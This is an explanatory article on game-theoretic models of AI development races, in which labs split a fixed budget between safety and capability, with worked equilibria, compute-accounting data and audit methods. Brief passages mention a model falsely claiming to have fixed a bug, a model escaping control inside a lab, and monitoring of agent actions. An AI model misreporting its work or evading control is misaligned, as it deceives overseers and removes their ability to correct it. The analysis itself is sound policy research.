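# Safety and capability under one fixed budget in models of AI development races

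## What it means for safety and capability to share one budget

In an AI development race, several developers each try to be the first to build a very powerful AI system. Researchers have built mathematical models of such races since at least 2013, mostly to work out how rivalry affects the care that developers take. In one family of these models, each developer divides a fixed stock of resources (money, computer chips or researchers' time) between capability and safety, so putting more into one leaves less for the other. Capability spending improves the developer's chance of winning the race, while safety spending lowers the chance that its system causes a disaster if it does win.

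The assumption that safety and capability share one fixed budget is a strong one. A company can sometimes raise more money and spend more on both, and a government or charity can pay for safety research that no developer would have bought. Predictions about policy depend on whether the assumption holds, because cheaper chips, bigger budgets and rules that reserve a share for safety may all have different effects when spending more on safety doesn't require spending less on capability.

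### The cost of moving 100 chips

*Opportunity Cost*, Henderson's entry in an encyclopedia of economics, defines the opportunity cost of a resource as the value of its next-best use. Suppose a lab has 1,000 chips, with 900 training its next model and 100 running safety tests, and it moves another 100 from training to testing. Its bills stay roughly the same, since it pays for the chips either way. Henderson similarly excludes room and board from the cost of going to college, because the student has to eat and sleep somewhere in any case. The lab does give up the training those 100 chips would have done, which matters in a race because it affects who wins.

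Suppose the lab has one rival, also with 900 chips in training, and each lab's chance of winning equals its share of all the chips in training. Before the move, the lab has 900 of 1,800 chips and a 50 percent chance of winning. Afterwards, it has 800 of 1,700 chips and a chance of about 47.1 percent. The opportunity cost of the extra safety is therefore about 2.9 percentage points of its chance of winning.

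That figure depends on the contest function, the rule that turns the developers' capability spending into their chances of winning. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a proportional rule, under which a player's chance is its own system's performance divided by the total performance of all players. If the lab with more training chips always won, moving the same 100 chips to safety would turn an even race into certain defeat. If luck decided nearly everything, moving them would barely change the lab's chances.

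### Prize, disaster and equilibrium

Most of these models have a single prize for the winner. Here the prize is worth 1 and the loser gets nothing. A disaster destroys the prize, so the winner collects only if its system turns out to be safe. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a disaster harms every player. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a catastrophe at any one lab wipes out what every lab stood to gain. A lab that speeds up therefore bears only part of the danger it adds.

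Leave the extra disaster cost aside for a moment and go back to the two labs. Suppose that a winner with 100 chips on safety has an 80 percent chance of a safe system, and a winner with 200 has an 84 percent chance. A lab's expected prize is its chance of winning multiplied by the chance that its system is safe. There are four cases:

| The lab's expected prize | Rival keeps 100 chips on safety | Rival moves to 200 |
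|---|---|---|
| Lab keeps 100 chips on safety | 0.400 | 0.424 |
| Lab moves to 200 | 0.395 | 0.420 |

In either column, the lab does better by keeping 100 chips on safety. The rival faces the same numbers, so both labs stay at 100. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. If both labs moved to 200, each lab's expected prize would rise from 0.40 to 0.42, and the safe probability (the chance that the race ends without disaster) would rise from 80 to 84 percent. But a lab that moves alone raises the safe probability only to about 81.9 percent and lowers its own expected prize. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school of the University of Chicago, describes the same problem in discussing a recent race model by two of its faculty and a co-author: each firm may prefer a slower and safer race, but competitive pressure makes it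 hard for any one of them to slow down.

If the second hundred chips raised the chance of a safe system to 88 percent instead of 84, a lab would gain by moving them to safety whatever its rival did. The break-even point is about 85 percent. The original improvement from 80 to 84 percent would also be enough to make a lab move on its own if a disaster, even one caused by the other lab, brought it a further loss of more than a quarter of the prize, on top of losing the prize itself. The bad equilibrium in the table therefore depends on the particular numbers, and much of the work in this field consists of finding out which numbers produce it.

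When each lab has only two choices, a table is enough to find the equilibrium. Jensen and colleagues let labs choose from a continuous range, so they find it by computer. They start from a guess, let each lab pick its best reply to the others' last choices, and repeat until the choices stop changing. At that point no lab can do better by changing only its own choice, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

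### The constraint and what follows from it

Write x for a developer's capability spending, s for its safety spending and R for its fixed budget. The whole arrangement is then one line:

x + s = R

The safety share is s/R, which is 10 percent for the lab that keeps 100 of its 1,000 chips on safety.

A developer could leave chips idle, making x + s less than R, but in these models it has no reason to, because an idle chip neither helps it win nor makes its system safer. Unused forces also have no value in the traditional Colonel Blotto game, in which two players distribute their forces over several battlefields. Roberson and Kvasov (2012), in *The non-constant-sum Colonel Blotto game*, describe the resources in this version as "use it or lose it".

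Because unspent budget is worth nothing, a developer only has to decide whether the next unit of budget is better spent on safety or capability, not whether safety is worth the money. In the table, moving the next 100 chips from training to safety would lower the lab's chance of winning by 5.9 percent (from 50 to 47.1) and raise its chance of a safe system by 5 percent (from 80 to 84). The lab keeps the chips in training because capability is slightly the better use.

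With a fixed budget, and if the labs lose only the prize in a disaster, doubling the prize would double every number in the table and change no choice. Although people often expect a richer prize to push developers into cutting safety, here it makes a safe win more valuable in the same proportion as it makes winning more valuable. A bigger prize affects the choice only when there is something else to weigh against it, such as the separate disaster cost.

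### Three ways to pay for safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level) divide a fixed budget of scarce resources between speed and safety. Real labs have at least one other use for their chips, which is serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes this use, so the shares for capability research, safety research and customers add up to one, starting at 50, 5 and 45 percent. It also cites a 2026 filing in which the AI company Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand for it has historically exceeded capacity. Both statements fit a fixed budget rather well, but they also show a limit of dividing it only between speed and safety,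 since a lab can take chips for safety from its customers and leave its training run alone. The line x + s = R assumes that the lab has already decided how much its customers get.

With open spending, the total is no longer fixed. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, each player buys as much computing power as it likes at a price per unit and divides it between safety and performance. Its payoff is its expected winnings minus what it spends. It therefore buys safety until another unit would add less to its expected winnings than the unit costs, and does the same for capability. The lab in the example could buy its 100 extra testing chips and keep all 900 in training. A chip for safety no longer has to displace a chip for capability, but the two kinds of spending still affect each other, because a prize is worth more effort when the winner is more likely to collect it. At least in the Blotto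 game, the two arrangements are more alike than they look. Kaźmierowski (2024), in *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs*, proves that a version in which resources cost something is strategically equivalent to a version without costs and with one extra battlefield. A natural interpretation is that resources assigned to the extra battlefield represent money the player keeps.

Earmarked resources, such as a grant that pays only for safety tests or a public institute whose staff would never have worked on a lab's products, can go only to safety. Using them does not reduce a developer's chance of winning, so their opportunity cost in the race is zero. The nearest published case, the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), goes further and gives the firms no control over safety progress. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, and the two firms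 choose only how fast to advance their own capabilities. Danger begins when the more advanced firm passes the threshold. If that firm is a distance D above the threshold and waits, safety catches up after a time D/g, but the firm gives up time in the lead. A similar picture lies behind the September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for slower capability development so that safety research and institutions could catch up.

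A single developer may well face all these arrangements at once. It may be unable to get more chips this year but free to hire more researchers at the going salary, and it may have a grant that it can spend only on testing. Choosing a model then means judging which of these limits constrains the developer most over the period being studied.

### Where the idea comes from

The first well-known model of an AI race, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016), has no budget. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins and avoids disaster with probability s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success; at e = 1, the team considers that success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability,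 including its own, each of n teams chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that formula gives 1 or more. When μ and e both equal 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and five teams choose s = 0.2, so going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent. If the two teams learn each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 percent.

In this model, each unit of safety lowers the score by one unit, and this rate is fixed. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that c is how fast a firm could develop the technology with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions. Since c already includes everything a firm owns, there is no separate stock of resources to divide, so we can't use the model to ask what a team would do with twice as much of it, or if safety required less of it.

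The idea of dividing one stock of resources came from the economics of growth. Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, studied an economy that splits its research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives, and found that a society may come to value safety over further growth in consumption. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, applied the approach to catastrophes that could end civilisation. In that model, a limited number of scientists and a limited number of workers are each divided between consumption and safety. This is x + s = R with consumption in the place of capability. The danger at any moment is proportional to C^ε · H^(−β), where C is total consumption and H is total safety output. If society keeps the shares fixed while the economy grows, the danger fades when β is larger than ε and explodes when β is smaller. This is an early form of the question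 of whether more resources for everything make the world safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) have since reworked the theory under the same title. The 2019 model has no rivals who might cut safety to get ahead, because one representative person chooses for everybody.

Jensen and colleagues modelled a race in which competitors buy computing power. They found that a higher price can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how quickly safety and performance grow with computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues then modelled racing firms with fixed resources, and found that spreading an industry's resources over more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

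The example of the two invented labs leaves several questions open. One is whether chips are the right thing to count, and how real developers split them. Another is whether labs with 2,000 chips each, instead of 1,000, would put a larger share into safety, and whether the race would end in disaster less often. It is also unclear what would change if testing needed fewer chips but training did not, or if a better system needed far more testing to be equally safe. Perhaps 50 of the 900 training chips add almost nothing to a lab's chance of winning, in which case the lab could move them to safety and be almost as likely to win. Finally, a government might give each lab 100 chips for safety tests alone, or order it to reserve 200 of its own for them. The labs might end up safer, or they might find a way to move the difference back into training.

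## Choosing the scarce resource and measuring how developers split it

A modeller has to decide what R measures before writing x + s = R. For each of the two invented labs, R is 1,000 chips, but it could also be a year's funding or a team of researchers. The choice affects how large the safety share looks and how long the equation stays true.

These models need a budget to be fixed only in the sense that the developer's choice between safety and capability doesn't change the total. The budget can still grow over time. In Gan's model of a lab that also serves customers, the lab's computing power doubles every six months in the main scenario, so a constant 5 percent safety share provides twice as much computing power after half a year. The lab still faces the same trade-off at every date, because any extra computing power for safety has to come from what the lab has at that time. The assumption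 breaks down when a lab that wants more safety can get more of the resource. It also breaks down, more slowly, when capability spending brings in revenue that pays for a bigger budget later.

### Money

Unspent money can pay for either safety tests or training runs, and a leading lab can change its total very quickly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of the registration document Anthropic filed before offering shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, the company offers about 801 million shares of its own at an estimated $70 to $78 each. That would raise $56 to $63 billion before expenses, more than two-fifths of the cash it already had.

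The cash figure overstates how freely Anthropic can spend. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives the planned spending in the title, while Mowshowitz puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Even the lower total is more than four times the cash on hand. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic must pay its cloud providers even if its customers leave, which they can do at any time. Anthropic can no longer spend money it has promised to a cloud provider on safety staff, though it can still use the chips that money pays for in safety work.

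Money is therefore a reasonable choice of R for a small lab funded by an annual grant, or for a division whose parent company sets its budget once a year, because the total probably won't change much during that year. A company that can raise $56 billion in one sale is likely to run out of something else first.

### Computing power

Moving compute from capability to safety is probably easier than moving it back. If Anthropic's computing power is the single pool that its filing describes, chips move between the two almost as easily as money does, but Gan reports that Anthropic also warns in the filing that it could end up holding leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits its needs poorly. Chips differ in kind (Anthropic uses Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's), and a large training run needs a great many of them wired closely together. A safety experiment can usually run on a small part of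 such a cluster, but a lab can't assemble the cluster from scattered machines that its safety team has finished with.

The total grows fast. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. That is about fourfold growth a year, or 12 percent a month and 41 percent a quarter. Anthropic probably had 1 million H100-equivalents or more at the end of 2025, and according to reports in spring 2026, its compute bill was doubling from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. Epoch AI calls all these estimates more tentative than its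 usual work.

Most of that growth comes from deals that labs signed earlier, so it does little to help a lab that decides today to do more testing. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install new hardware in early 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year. Supply is also tight. Epoch AI found that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 percent in 2026. But a lab in a hurry can sometimes rent hardware that is already installed, as Anthropic did when it agreed to rent an entire data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI.

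A modeller can reasonably hold a lab's compute constant for a few weeks, or for a quarter if a 40 percent error is tolerable. Over a year or two, it is better to let R grow on a schedule and assume that the lab can't change it. The size of Anthropic's commitments gives that assumption some support. At $6 billion a quarter, $567 billion would last more than 23 years, so the deals must cover several years of much higher spending. Revenue growth weakens the assumption. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI expects growth of this kind to let the company secure a larger share of the world's chips. If better models bring in that revenue, moving chips to safety today also reduces the number of chips the lab can get next year, an effect that a single-period model leaves out.

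It isn't always obvious whose chips belong in R. Cloud companies run OpenAI's models for their own customers on machines that OpenAI doesn't control. Counting those machines might add 25 percent to OpenAI's total, but OpenAI can't turn them over to safety research, so they don't belong in its budget. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and, on Epoch AI's best guess, gives slightly less than half of it to its AI lab, Google DeepMind. DeepMind's total is fixed only as long as Google's managers don't change it, since they could give the lab chips from Google's cloud business or recommendation systems.

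The limit may also apply to the whole industry. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so each could still grow by outbidding users who aren't in the race. Supply is growing too. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 percent of the world's compute and grew a third faster than the total, they would hold about 80 percent within five years. After that, extra chips for one lab would come largely from the other, so a model would need to limit their combined budget as well as each lab's own.

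### Researchers

Researchers are harder to reassign than chips. An engineer who keeps training runs going could probably help with large-scale safety tests after a few weeks, since much of the code is the same. Someone who has spent years studying how to make training more efficient would take longer to become good at detecting deception in a model. A person who joined a lab to work on safety may also resign if told to work on capability, which makes part of the staff something like an earmarked resource.

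A lab can change its staff total within months if it pays enough. Epoch AI recounts how Meta tried to catch up in late 2025 by offering top researchers enormous pay packages. But the field grows only as fast as people can learn the work. When a lab hires from a rival, its own R rises and the rival's falls, which doesn't happen when it orders newly made chips. It's probably fair to treat staff numbers as constant for six months or a year in a single lab, and for somewhat longer across all labs.

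Computing power has also started to substitute for researchers. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that Anthropic's model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figures come from Anthropic's own index, for which Claude itself graded about 15,000 tasks drawn from internal records. A lab that is short of safety researchers can now make up for some of them with chips. This strengthens the case for treating compute as the scarce resource, although moving a chip to safety still achieves little if no researcher or AI model has a useful experiment to run on it.

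The choice of resource greatly affects the measured safety share. Suppose each capability researcher in a lab uses three times as much compute as each safety researcher. If safety takes 6 percent of the research compute, it employs about 16 percent of the researchers. A model of how compute is divided would therefore overstate the safety share by a factor of nearly three if it took that share from a staff list.

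### What developers have disclosed

The best public figure on how a developer splits its compute comes from Anthropic. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which sets out ways to track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the compute goes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that from 13 to 20 July, safety took about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, and research driven by AI took about 12 percent.

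The 6 percent is a share of research compute, so it leaves out the chips that serve customers. Gan takes a broader figure from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending is for something other than serving paying customers. If that lab is Anthropic, and if all of that spending were AI research, safety would take about 4.4 percent of total compute. The true share could be lower, because the 73 percent may include internal uses unrelated to research, or a little higher, because 73 percent is a minimum. It can't be above 6 percent unless July was unusual. The estimate combines dollars with chip time, and one week with a longer accounting period, so it supports nothing more precise than "around 4 or 5 percent."

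A single week is a short sample. If a lab's safety team uses 60 units of compute every week and capability research uses 940, the safety share is 6 percent. If a big training run then ends and 500 of the capability units go to customers for a week, the share doubles to 12 percent, even though the safety team still uses 60 units. Anthropic expects its own numbers to shift if labs coordinate to slow down. It plans to let outside evaluators check them, which would help more with honest reporting than with the short sample.

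According to IT之家, Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the compute share doesn't measure the whole safety effort. This is true, but it matters less for a model in which R is compute, because that model is about how much compute safety takes away from capability. Still, the 6 percent doesn't measure how much a company cares about safety or how safe its systems are.

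Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic don't show how either lab divides its chips, but the totals help show how much compute a given share represents. Four percent of a million H100-equivalents is 40,000, about two-fifths of OpenAI's total at the end of 2023. As its total compute grows, a lab can therefore run far more safety experiments than before even if the share it gives to safety falls. Whether the share or the amount matters more for avoiding disaster depends on how much harder safety becomes as systems improve.

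Publications offer another, much rougher measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counted 59 blog posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind. It used a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capability or something else. It then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a trend for each company. Safety's share of publications was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic.

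The count doesn't establish that Anthropic had been moving resources out of safety. Its 86 posts cover five years, or about 17 a year. If half of a year's posts are about safety, chance alone gives that year's share a 90 percent margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The piece lists counting every item as equal as its biggest fault, and notes that Anthropic's product teams may simply have begun to publish more. Tan (2026), in *Labs' unpublishable alignment science*, suspects that labs hold alignment research they can never publish because it would reveal how they train their models. If so, a count of publications also leaves out the safety work closest to capability.

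Headcounts might be a better measure, but there seems to be no reliable public count of how a leading lab's researchers are divided between safety and capability. Anyone making such a count would also have to decide how to classify the many people who work on both.

### One experiment, two uses

The equation assigns every chip to either x or s, but a real experiment can contribute to both. Suppose a lab builds a test that catches its model claiming to have fixed a bug when it hasn't, and then trains the model until it stops doing so. The same training run makes the model more honest, which is a gain in safety, and a better programmer, which will please customers and speed up the lab's own research.

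The definition also depends on what people want to do with it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that governments or companies could use to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that goes into it. They set three criteria: cutting the compute that counts as capability should slow progress substantially, it should still do so if companies rename or rearrange their work to escape the label, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity. They note that counting everything an AI company does as capability would meet all three, but they reject this definition because they want companies to be free to spend the remaining compute on safety, and because public access to models spreads power and information.

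Their own proposal leaves some work out of the capability total, such as "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". When in doubt, they count an activity as capability, because they think it is much worse to miss work that speeds up AI than to include work that doesn't. They also care little about how they classify work that uses hardly any compute.

These choices are sensible for a speed limit, but they make s harder to measure. Subtracting capability from the total doesn't leave only safety, because the remainder may include product development. And since doubtful cases count as capability, safety work with a side benefit for capability isn't counted as safety. Narrow safety compute under this definition is therefore best read as a minimum for all the compute that makes systems safer.

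### Logging and auditing the split

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could regularly produce such figures and how outsiders could check them. The company would first log every job that runs on its chips, recording the chip-hours, chip type and time. For research jobs, it would also record the owner, the code and data, and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. Without these links, the company could class an internal request as harmless office work even when the AI agent answering it had launched a training experiment.

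The company then converts different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. Without this step, a lab could give its safety team the oldest machines and report an inflated safety share. If the 100 safety chips in the invented lab ran at half the speed of the other 900, the real safety share would be about 5.3 percent instead of 10 percent.

Next, people and AI systems would together sort the jobs into capability and non-capability. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability if it has any positive effect on capability, even when it also helps safety. The honesty experiment would therefore count entirely as capability. Chips that are switched off, broken or waiting as spares get a separate category.

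The result is a breakdown of the company's whole stock. In the example that Dean and Larsen made up to illustrate it, capability research takes 64 percent of compute, non-capability research 4 percent, classifiers that check for misuse 4 percent and idle chips 7 percent, with the rest serving customers. From these numbers one can work out at least four safety shares, if we take all the non-capability research to be safety research:

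| What counts as safety | What it is a share of | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capability research | All compute | 4% |
| Non-capability research | All research compute | 5.9% |
| Non-capability research and misuse classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Non-capability research and misuse classifiers | Research compute and classifiers | 11.1% |

The second row happens to be very close to Anthropic's 6 percent. The right row for a race model depends on which danger the model describes. If disaster means a customer using the system to make a weapon, the classifiers belong in s. If it means a new AI model escaping control inside the lab, the classifiers matter less than monitoring of the company's own agents. Anthropic runs such monitoring, and according to IT之家 it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion agent actions it checked in August 2026. At that volume, the compute involved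 may not be trivial.

The company would publish its breakdown perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and short descriptions of, say, 30 non-capability projects. It would pick these at random, with a project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it uses. Suppose that 10 percent of the compute labelled non-capability goes to capability work, and that an auditor can recognise such work from the description. The chance that the auditor finds at least one mislabelled project among the 30 is about 96 percent. If only 2 percent is mislabelled, the chance falls to about 45 percent, so the method would often miss small cheats.

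It can't reveal jobs that never entered the log, so an independent auditor would have to look for those. Compute outside the company's own records and mislabelled capability work are among the evasions that most worry Dean and Larsen. Both can happen without anyone intending to lie, once staff know which number has to look good. Dean and Larsen recommend publishing the figures where false statements carry a penalty, eventually in financial disclosures. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs this kind of audit, because a developer can break almost any rule by using compute that nobody monitors.

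Dean and Larsen consider the basic method too weak to withstand a company that wants to cheat. With extra measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, auditors could distinguish a lab that uses 20 percent of its compute for capability from one that uses 64 percent, but the estimate would be much too coarse to measure a safety share of 4 percent. A modeller would therefore learn little about s even from an audit that fully achieved its purpose.

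### How a wrong label misleads a model

Let σ be the true safety share, s/R. Suppose the records label a fraction a of the safety work as capability, and a fraction b of the capability work as safety. The measured share m is then

m = σ(1 − a) + (1 − σ)b

In the invented lab, σ is 10 percent. If 5 percent of the safety work is counted as capability and there are no other mistakes, the measured share is 9.5 percent, a negligible error. If 5 percent of the capability work is counted as safety instead, the measured share is 14.5 percent. The second error is nine times as large because there is nine times as much capability work to mislabel. When safety is a small part of the total, counting even a small fraction of capability work as safety can greatly inflate the measured share.

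Solving for the true share gives σ = (m − b)/(1 − a − b). For Anthropic's 6 percent, the result depends heavily on error rates that nobody outside the company knows. If 2 percent of capability work was counted as safety (b = 0.02, a = 0), the true share would be about 4.1 percent. If instead 30 percent of safety work was counted as capability (a = 0.3, b = 0), it would be about 8.6 percent.

Such errors carry over into predictions. Suppose the invented lab relabels 45 training chips as safety chips and changes nothing else. In the earlier example, a second hundred safety chips raised the chance of a safe system from 80 to 84 percent. A modeller who believes the new label and spreads that gain evenly over the hundred chips will predict a rise to 81.8 percent, when the chance actually stays at 80 percent.

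Work that serves both purposes can be a more serious problem, because it can reverse the predicted equilibrium. In the earlier example, neither lab wanted to move a second hundred chips to safety. Now suppose that 40 of those 100 chips run experiments like the honesty test, which help capability as much as ordinary training would. A lab that moves all 100 still has the equivalent of 840 chips in capability. Against a rival with 900, its chance of winning is about 48.3 percent, so it falls by 1.7 percentage points instead of 2.9. The lab's expected prize rises from 0.400 to about 0.406. Moving the chips now benefits each lab whatever its rival does, so both end up with 200 chips on safety.

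A modeller who counts the 40 chips only as safety will overstate how much capability a lab gives up for safety and predict that both labs stay at 100. Counting them only as capability, as Dean and Larsen's rule would, gives the right chance of winning but attributes to the other 60 chips a safety gain that took all 100 to produce. The model would then overestimate the benefit of any later increase in pure safety work. To avoid both mistakes, the records would need a third column for mixed work, with an estimate of how much each job contributes to safety and to capability.

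## Writing down and solving a basic model

The basic model has two labs. Each divides a budget R between capability spending (x) and safety spending (s), without seeing the other's choice. To finish the model, we need payoffs, a contest function, and a rule that turns safety spending into a chance of safety.

### Choosing the pieces

Lab 1's chance of winning is

x₁/(x₁ + x₂)

This is the proportional rule from the example with 1,000 chips. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007), a survey of models in which rivals fight over resources, describes a more general version in which each x is raised to the power m. A larger m makes the bigger spender more likely to win. A lab that spends twice as much as its rival wins 67 percent of the time at m = 1, 80 percent at m = 2 and 99.9 percent at m = 10. The basic model uses m = 1.

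The main alternative is a logistic rule, in which each lab's chance of winning depends on the difference between the labs' spending instead of the ratio. Gan applies it to the dates when labs finish, choosing numbers so that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab that spends nothing on capability still has some chance of winning under the logistic rule, but has none under the proportional rule if its rival spends anything. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate either rule from real conflicts, so a modeller has to choose mostly by plausibility and convenience.

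If lab i wins, the chance that its system is safe is

sᵢ/(1 + sᵢ)

This rule comes from Jensen and colleagues, who treat s as the odds of avoiding disaster. One unit of safety spending gives a 50 percent chance of a safe system, two units give 67 percent and four give 80 percent. Each unit helps less than the one before, and no amount makes a system perfectly safe. Armstrong and colleagues instead treat s as the probability of safety, so a team can make its system perfectly safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which models two countries racing towards superintelligence, limits each player to two options, racing with a safety level of 0.85 or observing a moratorium with a safety level of 1.

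As before, a lab collects the prize, now worth V, only if it wins and its system is safe. Every lab also loses d if there is a disaster, whichever lab caused it. In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster, and a more capable system is no harder to make safe.

### The equilibrium condition

We start with d = 0. As in the chip example, a lab benefits from moving a little budget from safety to capability if this raises its chance of winning by a larger percentage than it lowers the chance of a safe system.

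Suppose that n labs each spend x on capability and s on safety. If one lab moves a small amount of its budget from safety to capability, its chance of winning rises at a proportional rate of (n − 1)/(nx) per unit moved, and the chance of safety falls at a proportional rate of 1/(s(1 + s)). In equilibrium the two rates are equal.

A disaster cost makes safety count for more. Avoiding a disaster after winning is now worth V + d to the lab instead of V, while winning a safe race instead of losing it is still worth only V. The loss of safety therefore counts 1 + d/V times as much. The cost d doesn't affect the other side of the comparison, because when all labs are equally safe, a change in who wins leaves the chance of disaster the same. Replacing x with R − s and rearranging gives

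((n − 1)/n)·s(1 + s) = (1 + d/V)(R − s)

In words, for the last bit of budget that a lab spends on capability, the gain from a higher chance of winning equals the loss from a lower chance of safety.

For two labs with R = 5 and d = 0, the condition becomes s(1 + s)/2 = 5 − s, which gives s = 2 and x = 3. Both proportional rates are then one-sixth per unit, the safe probability is two-thirds, and each lab's expected prize is a third of V. The 40 percent safety share in this baseline case follows from numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and is unrelated to the 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic disclosed.

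Repeated best replies lead to the same solution. If both labs start with s = 4, they cut safety to 2.5, then to about 2.07, then to 2.01, approaching 2. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar process, in which each team skimps a little more on safety in response to the others. In this model, safety stays well above zero. Even against a rival that puts its whole budget into capability, a lab's best reply is s = 1.83, because winning with an unsafe system is worth nothing.

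The model resembles an older one in the economics of conflict, called "guns versus butter". Two sides each divide a fixed stock of resources between weapons and production, then fight over everything they have produced. With the proportional contest and equal stocks, Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that each side spends half its stock on weapons. If the chance of safety rose linearly with safety spending, labs in the basic model would spend only a third of their budgets on capability. They would spend less because a lab that cuts safety bears the full loss in the value of its own win, whereas a side that makes more weapons reduces a prize that its enemy also helps produce.

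### An informal rule from 2018

A forum post reached much the same comparison without solving for an equilibrium. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, by a user called rk who did much of the work with Nuño Sempere, considers two players with fixed resources. A player should move funds from safety to capability only if

(relative fall in the chance of safety)/(relative rise in the chance of winning) < relative loss if the rival wins

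Suppose a move would cut a lab's chance of a safe system by 4 percent of its current level and raise its chance of winning by 10 percent. The left side is then 0.4. If the lab expects its rival's win to be worth half as much to it as its own, the right side is 0.5, and the lab should move the funds.

The basic model is the special case where d = 0. A rival's win is then worth nothing to the lab, so the right side is 1 and we again compare two percentages. When d = 2V, a safe win is better than a disaster by 3V, and a safe loss is better by 2V. If both labs are equally safe, the right side is then 1/3, so the chance of winning has to rise three times as fast as the chance of safety falls.

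The 2018 rule also covers labs that aren't equally safe. With d = 2V, suppose a lab has a 50 percent chance of building a safe system and its rival has an 80 percent chance. If disaster counts as zero, the expected value to the lab is 1.5V if it wins and 1.6V if its rival wins. The lab would prefer to lose, so it should move funds to safety. However, the rule applies to one lab responding to a known split by its rival, and in an equilibrium both labs must follow it at once.

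A reader corrected a mistake in one of the post's examples, about a reckless rival, and rk accepted the correction. In that example, as a lab moves funds from safety to capability, its chance of winning rises linearly towards one-half and its chance of safety falls linearly to the rival's level. The lab should start moving funds only if its initial chance of winning is below one-quarter, however reckless the rival is.

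The post is most useful on the case where the bigger spender always wins. If both labs in the basic model spend the same on capability, either can double its chance of winning by spending slightly more, which barely reduces safety. The other lab then does the same, and the only equilibrium has both labs spending all 5 units on capability, with a safe probability of zero. Raising d doesn't help, even to a thousand times the prize, because each small increase in capability spending adds so little danger. The outcome is safer when luck also affects who wins. With m = 20, two labs choose s of about 0.35 and the safe probability is 26 percent. With m = 2, it is 59 percent.

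The highest score also always wins in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but a team that doesn't know the others' capabilities can't be sure that a small cut in safety will put it ahead. Surprisingly, they found that more information makes the race more dangerous. A comment under the 2018 post attributes this to the loss of uncertainty, which had made small cuts in safety less tempting.

### When labs care more about disaster

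With two labs and R = 5, raising the disaster cost d from zero to 2V raises safety spending s from 2 to 3 and the safe probability from 67 to 75 percent. Raising s to 4, which gives a safe probability of 80 percent, requires d = 9V. The safe probability cannot exceed 83 percent, because a lab that spent its whole budget on safety would have 5 to 1 odds of a safe outcome.

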